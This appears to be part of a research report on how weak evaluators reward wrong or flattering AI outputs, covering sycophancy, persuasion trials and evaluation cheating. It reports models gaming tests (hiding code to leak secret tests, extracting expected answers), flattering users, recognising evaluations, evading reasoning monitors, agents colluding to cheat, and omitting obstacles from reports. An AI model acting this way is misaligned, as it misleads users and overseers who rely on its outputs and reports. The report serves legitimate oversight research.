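The study's programming task comes closest to pairing an informed policy with a poorly informed evaluator. For about two-thirds of the problems, the policy could read the entire description, which specifies what a correct program must do. The reward rule and the human evaluators relied on a few easy tests, and the evaluators approved a larger share of wrong programs after the policy was trained.

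But a policy can have all the information and lack the skill to use it. Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% for the released starting policy, so most of its attempts failed. A much more capable policy could earn full reward by writing a correct program, which would also pass the two easy tests. A weak policy often can't write one, so training can only reinforce the wrong programs that pass. Greater ability could reduce the problem here, unlike in the story example, where the evaluator sometimes prefers the false answer.

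Wen and colleagues could check the programming result using the verdicts they already have, by comparing problems whose descriptions fit into 384 tokens with those that the code cut short. If the effect is just as large on the complete descriptions, missing text at test time isn't the explanation, though the policy would still have trained on some incomplete ones.

### Later experiments

No one appears to have replicated the human study since, or to have run the missing case on QuALITY. Several newer papers are relevant to parts of the dispute, and most use automatic judges.

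In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared the same judges with and without the source that an answer had to agree with. On a benchmark of claims checked against documents, three judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source and between 78% and 80% with it, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source. This supports the view that hiding the story was a major handicap. Source material also helped a model answer questions. On another set of questions, Llama 3.1 answered 32% correctly with no material and 93% with all of it, without any extra training.

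Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers in response to a judge's complaints. In question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source, the answers became worse. In a test of following instructions, complaints from a judge that couldn't see the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the system to revise raised it to 87%. The uninformed judge's mistaken complaints caused the harm, and the system had not been trained to win approval.

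Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did train models. In 814 runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". After training with a lenient judge that had no answer key, a Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the key. But it mostly learned the judge's mistakes on specific questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

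The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The policies trained by Wen and colleagues wrote whole arguments, which leave far more room for a convincing style than one-word answers do. They may plausibly have learned a style that was also convincing on unfamiliar questions, as the human results suggest.

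A judge's consistent mistakes about a type of question also carried over to the trained model. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the Llama model then refused to answer 98% of the questions of this type that it had previously answered correctly. Yue and Vance call this a blind spot, although the judge rejected right answers rather than approving wrong ones.

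Wang's results are a reason to be cautious about accuracy curves like the one from the repaired run. In two settings, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers to new problems rose by 13 and 23 points during training. When the policy always chose its most likely next token, accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. Under one judge, approval of answers to new problems still rose from 57% to 91%.

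*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the original claim about RLHF, though it doesn't repeat the human study. After RLHF, an evaluator gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the same benchmark, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). On a political neutrality benchmark, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words. These counts show that misleading language can become more common as ratings rise, but they don't measure how often the evaluator approved a wrong answer.

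## 2025 and 2026: what deployed models and persuasion trials show

Wen and colleagues studied two small models they had trained for their study. Far larger models with millions of users have also received undeserved approval. But the evidence about these larger models comes from three kinds of evaluator that people often confuse, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Paid annotators, such as the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, follow instructions and mostly judge answers to other people's questions, while ordinary users judge answers to their own, for instance by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users know their situation better than an annotator would, but they have no duty to check anything, and they often ask because they don't know the answer. Automatic scorers are programs or models that grade outputs, such as unit tests. A person who reads an output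 may immediately see what a scorer missed. A reward model belongs in the same group as the people whose ratings it learned to predict, although it adds mistakes of its own.

Developers combine all three evaluators, in proportions that are hard to establish from outside. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described ChatGPT's training as fine-tuning on good answers, written by people or by existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI didn't give the signals' weights or say which came from annotators. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its 2026 flagship to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would fit any mixture of the three evaluators.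 Judging by the tasks, automatic scorers probably matter more for programming, where a program can test the result, than for advice about a quarrel.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a single-minded pursuit of human approval that may exploit quirks in the evaluators without improving the answers.

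The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.7 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid answer earns 0.78 and the flattering one 0.58. If the primary signal's weight drops to 30%, the candid answer earns 0.73 and the flattering one 0.78. The developer has changed only the weights, without deciding to reward flattery.

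OpenAI's two accounts of the episode differ slightly on how new the thumbs feedback signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes it as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. The second account, published three days later, describes it as an addition in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way.

Before launch, the update's results in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, experienced staff who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style,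 and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and 500 million people used the product each week.

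User approval may have misled OpenAI. It had a vague warning from people who had read many of the outputs, but it trusted a favourable measurement of what users liked. A developer who watched average approval in the worked example near the start would have made the same mistake.

OpenAI found the fault and reversed it within days, and some of the feedback that exposed it came from users. This differs from a case in which the evaluator can't see the error, because people recognized the flattery once they had seen enough of it. The quick correction is reassuring only about faults that people can notice. A user who likes a subtly wrong answer about tax may click thumbs-up and never complain, so the same process could run for months without a warning.

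The case is good evidence that user approval can help push a deployed model away from what its developer wants, but weak evidence about errors that careful people would miss. OpenAI didn't report a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so that signal's separate effect is unknown. The case also involved only one model, so it can't show whether a more capable one would have flattered people more.

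### What users prefer in experiments

Two experiments from 2026 support the idea that users reward agreement. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports on a study that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March. The researchers first gave 11 models real requests for advice that people had already answered. People endorsed the writer's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 cases where most readers of a Reddit forum had found the writer at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

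In another experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked once with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again. Training a model on these people's ratings would therefore have made it more flattering.

A second Korean article, Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), describes the other experiment, by Hall and Hart. In it, 438 people each discussed one of their own relationship problems with one of three chatbots. People enjoyed the chatbot that affirmed their views more than the one that challenged them, and were more inclined to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The third, a popular chatbot without special instructions, had much the same effect as the affirming one.

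These users noticed some difference between the chatbots, since they would favour the affirming one if asked about enjoyment and the challenging one if asked about learning. A quarrel described by one side also has no established correct answer. The Reddit verdicts are a useful outside opinion, but the models' rate of agreement with users still isn't a false positive rate of the kind Wen and colleagues measured.

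How sycophantic chatbots are depends a lot on the question. According to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a German article from November 2026, researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes and justifies their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. Chatbots objected nine times out of ten, though some agreed with the user in morally grey cases. The models were at least a year old, so the result can't be used to rank current ones. Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's own target on its sycophancy test.

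### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger trials have measured how well models change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. A model with web search did most of the checking, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

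Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned identically for conversation, larger models were more persuasive, and ten times as much pretraining computation added about 1.8 points to their persuasive effect. The larger models' claims were also more accurate. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

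One part of the study comes close to targeting the evaluator. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N sampling. This selection raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, which was used without this selection.

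Models that companies had already trained extensively gained less from selection, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that such models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. This uniformity could also limit best-of-N attacks on other evaluators, whatever the model's ability.

The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that the fact-checking model rated as accurate.

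| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Using GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 points |

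The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but the last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. The number of claims mattered more. The most effective of eight prompting strategies told the model to supply facts and evidence. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 under the others, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

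This mechanism is milder than the blind spot in the worked example, where the errors themselves earned extra approval. Here, listeners seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence and given little or no weight to mistakes in it. Training a model to change beliefs would then favour saying more, and errors would accumulate unless something else in training penalized them.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

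The June 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared models with skilled people in four preregistered experiments. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations, each with either a person or a model, and weren't told which. In the first three experiments, the person or model argued for a position on a British policy issue.

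The models were more persuasive than every human group tested. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

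The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The gap closed only when the models were held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, at which point they did exactly as well as the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. A developer could try the same restriction on a model that argues to human evaluators, though the model could still quote selectively in a short argument, as the advisers did in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues.

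In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new donation.

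The result most relevant to oversight is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. So if users were asked how much they learned instead of how much they enjoyed a conversation, a model could raise its rating with invented facts.

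Still, persuading someone of an opinion differs from getting a wrong answer past a checker. A political position usually has no answer key, and a person who changes their mind after hearing true and relevant facts hasn't made an error. An effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale can come from many people moving a little, but a checker has to accept or reject an answer. The participants had a conversation and reported their views. Nobody asked them to look for false claims or paid them for finding any, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for correct verdicts.

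The trials therefore show that people are poor at filtering out false claims in ordinary conversation, which is how many users encounter a chatbot. They don't show how well an annotator would do with a source document and a reason to check it. In a closer test, listeners would have the same conversations but be paid for each false claim they identified. The test could also compare models of different sizes that were selected for approval in the same way, a comparison the 2026 experiments didn't include.

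### Scores that depend on what counts as cheating

Researchers have found some of the most blatant exploitation in tests with automatic scorers. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

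| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It didn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and it noted that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

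A developer who relied on the scorer alone would have credited the model with a horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's standard method gives. But METR recognized the cheating, so these weren't human blind spots. Some of the cheating also differs from the wrong answers in this report's earlier experiments, because a model that copies the expected answer out of hidden code may submit a correct answer. The evaluator is then mistaken only about how the model produced it. The figure of 11.3 hours could still be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR failed to detect as success.

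METR took some reassurance from how open this misbehaviour was, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch it, the company would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

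The test measured a finished model, so it doesn't show that training against automatic scorers taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, although that explanation is plausible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also found OpenAI agents strongly interested in how an automatic scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the models' abilities in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

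Among later models, more capable systems don't always cheat more. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The startup Gray Swan compared current models from several companies on 25 scenarios in which they could game an evaluation. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article citing a TechCrunch report, gives the rates as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences between advanced models suggest that a developer's training choices matter a great deal, perhaps more than the model's general ability.

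A low rate can also mean that a model recognizes the test. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation, quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Gray Swan's figure is therefore a less certain limit on how the model behaves elsewhere.

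OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles the behavior of the agent in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that discards its error messages. The evaluator is again a person, who can catch the omission only if they know which obstacles the model ran into. Users who read only the final report don't have that information.
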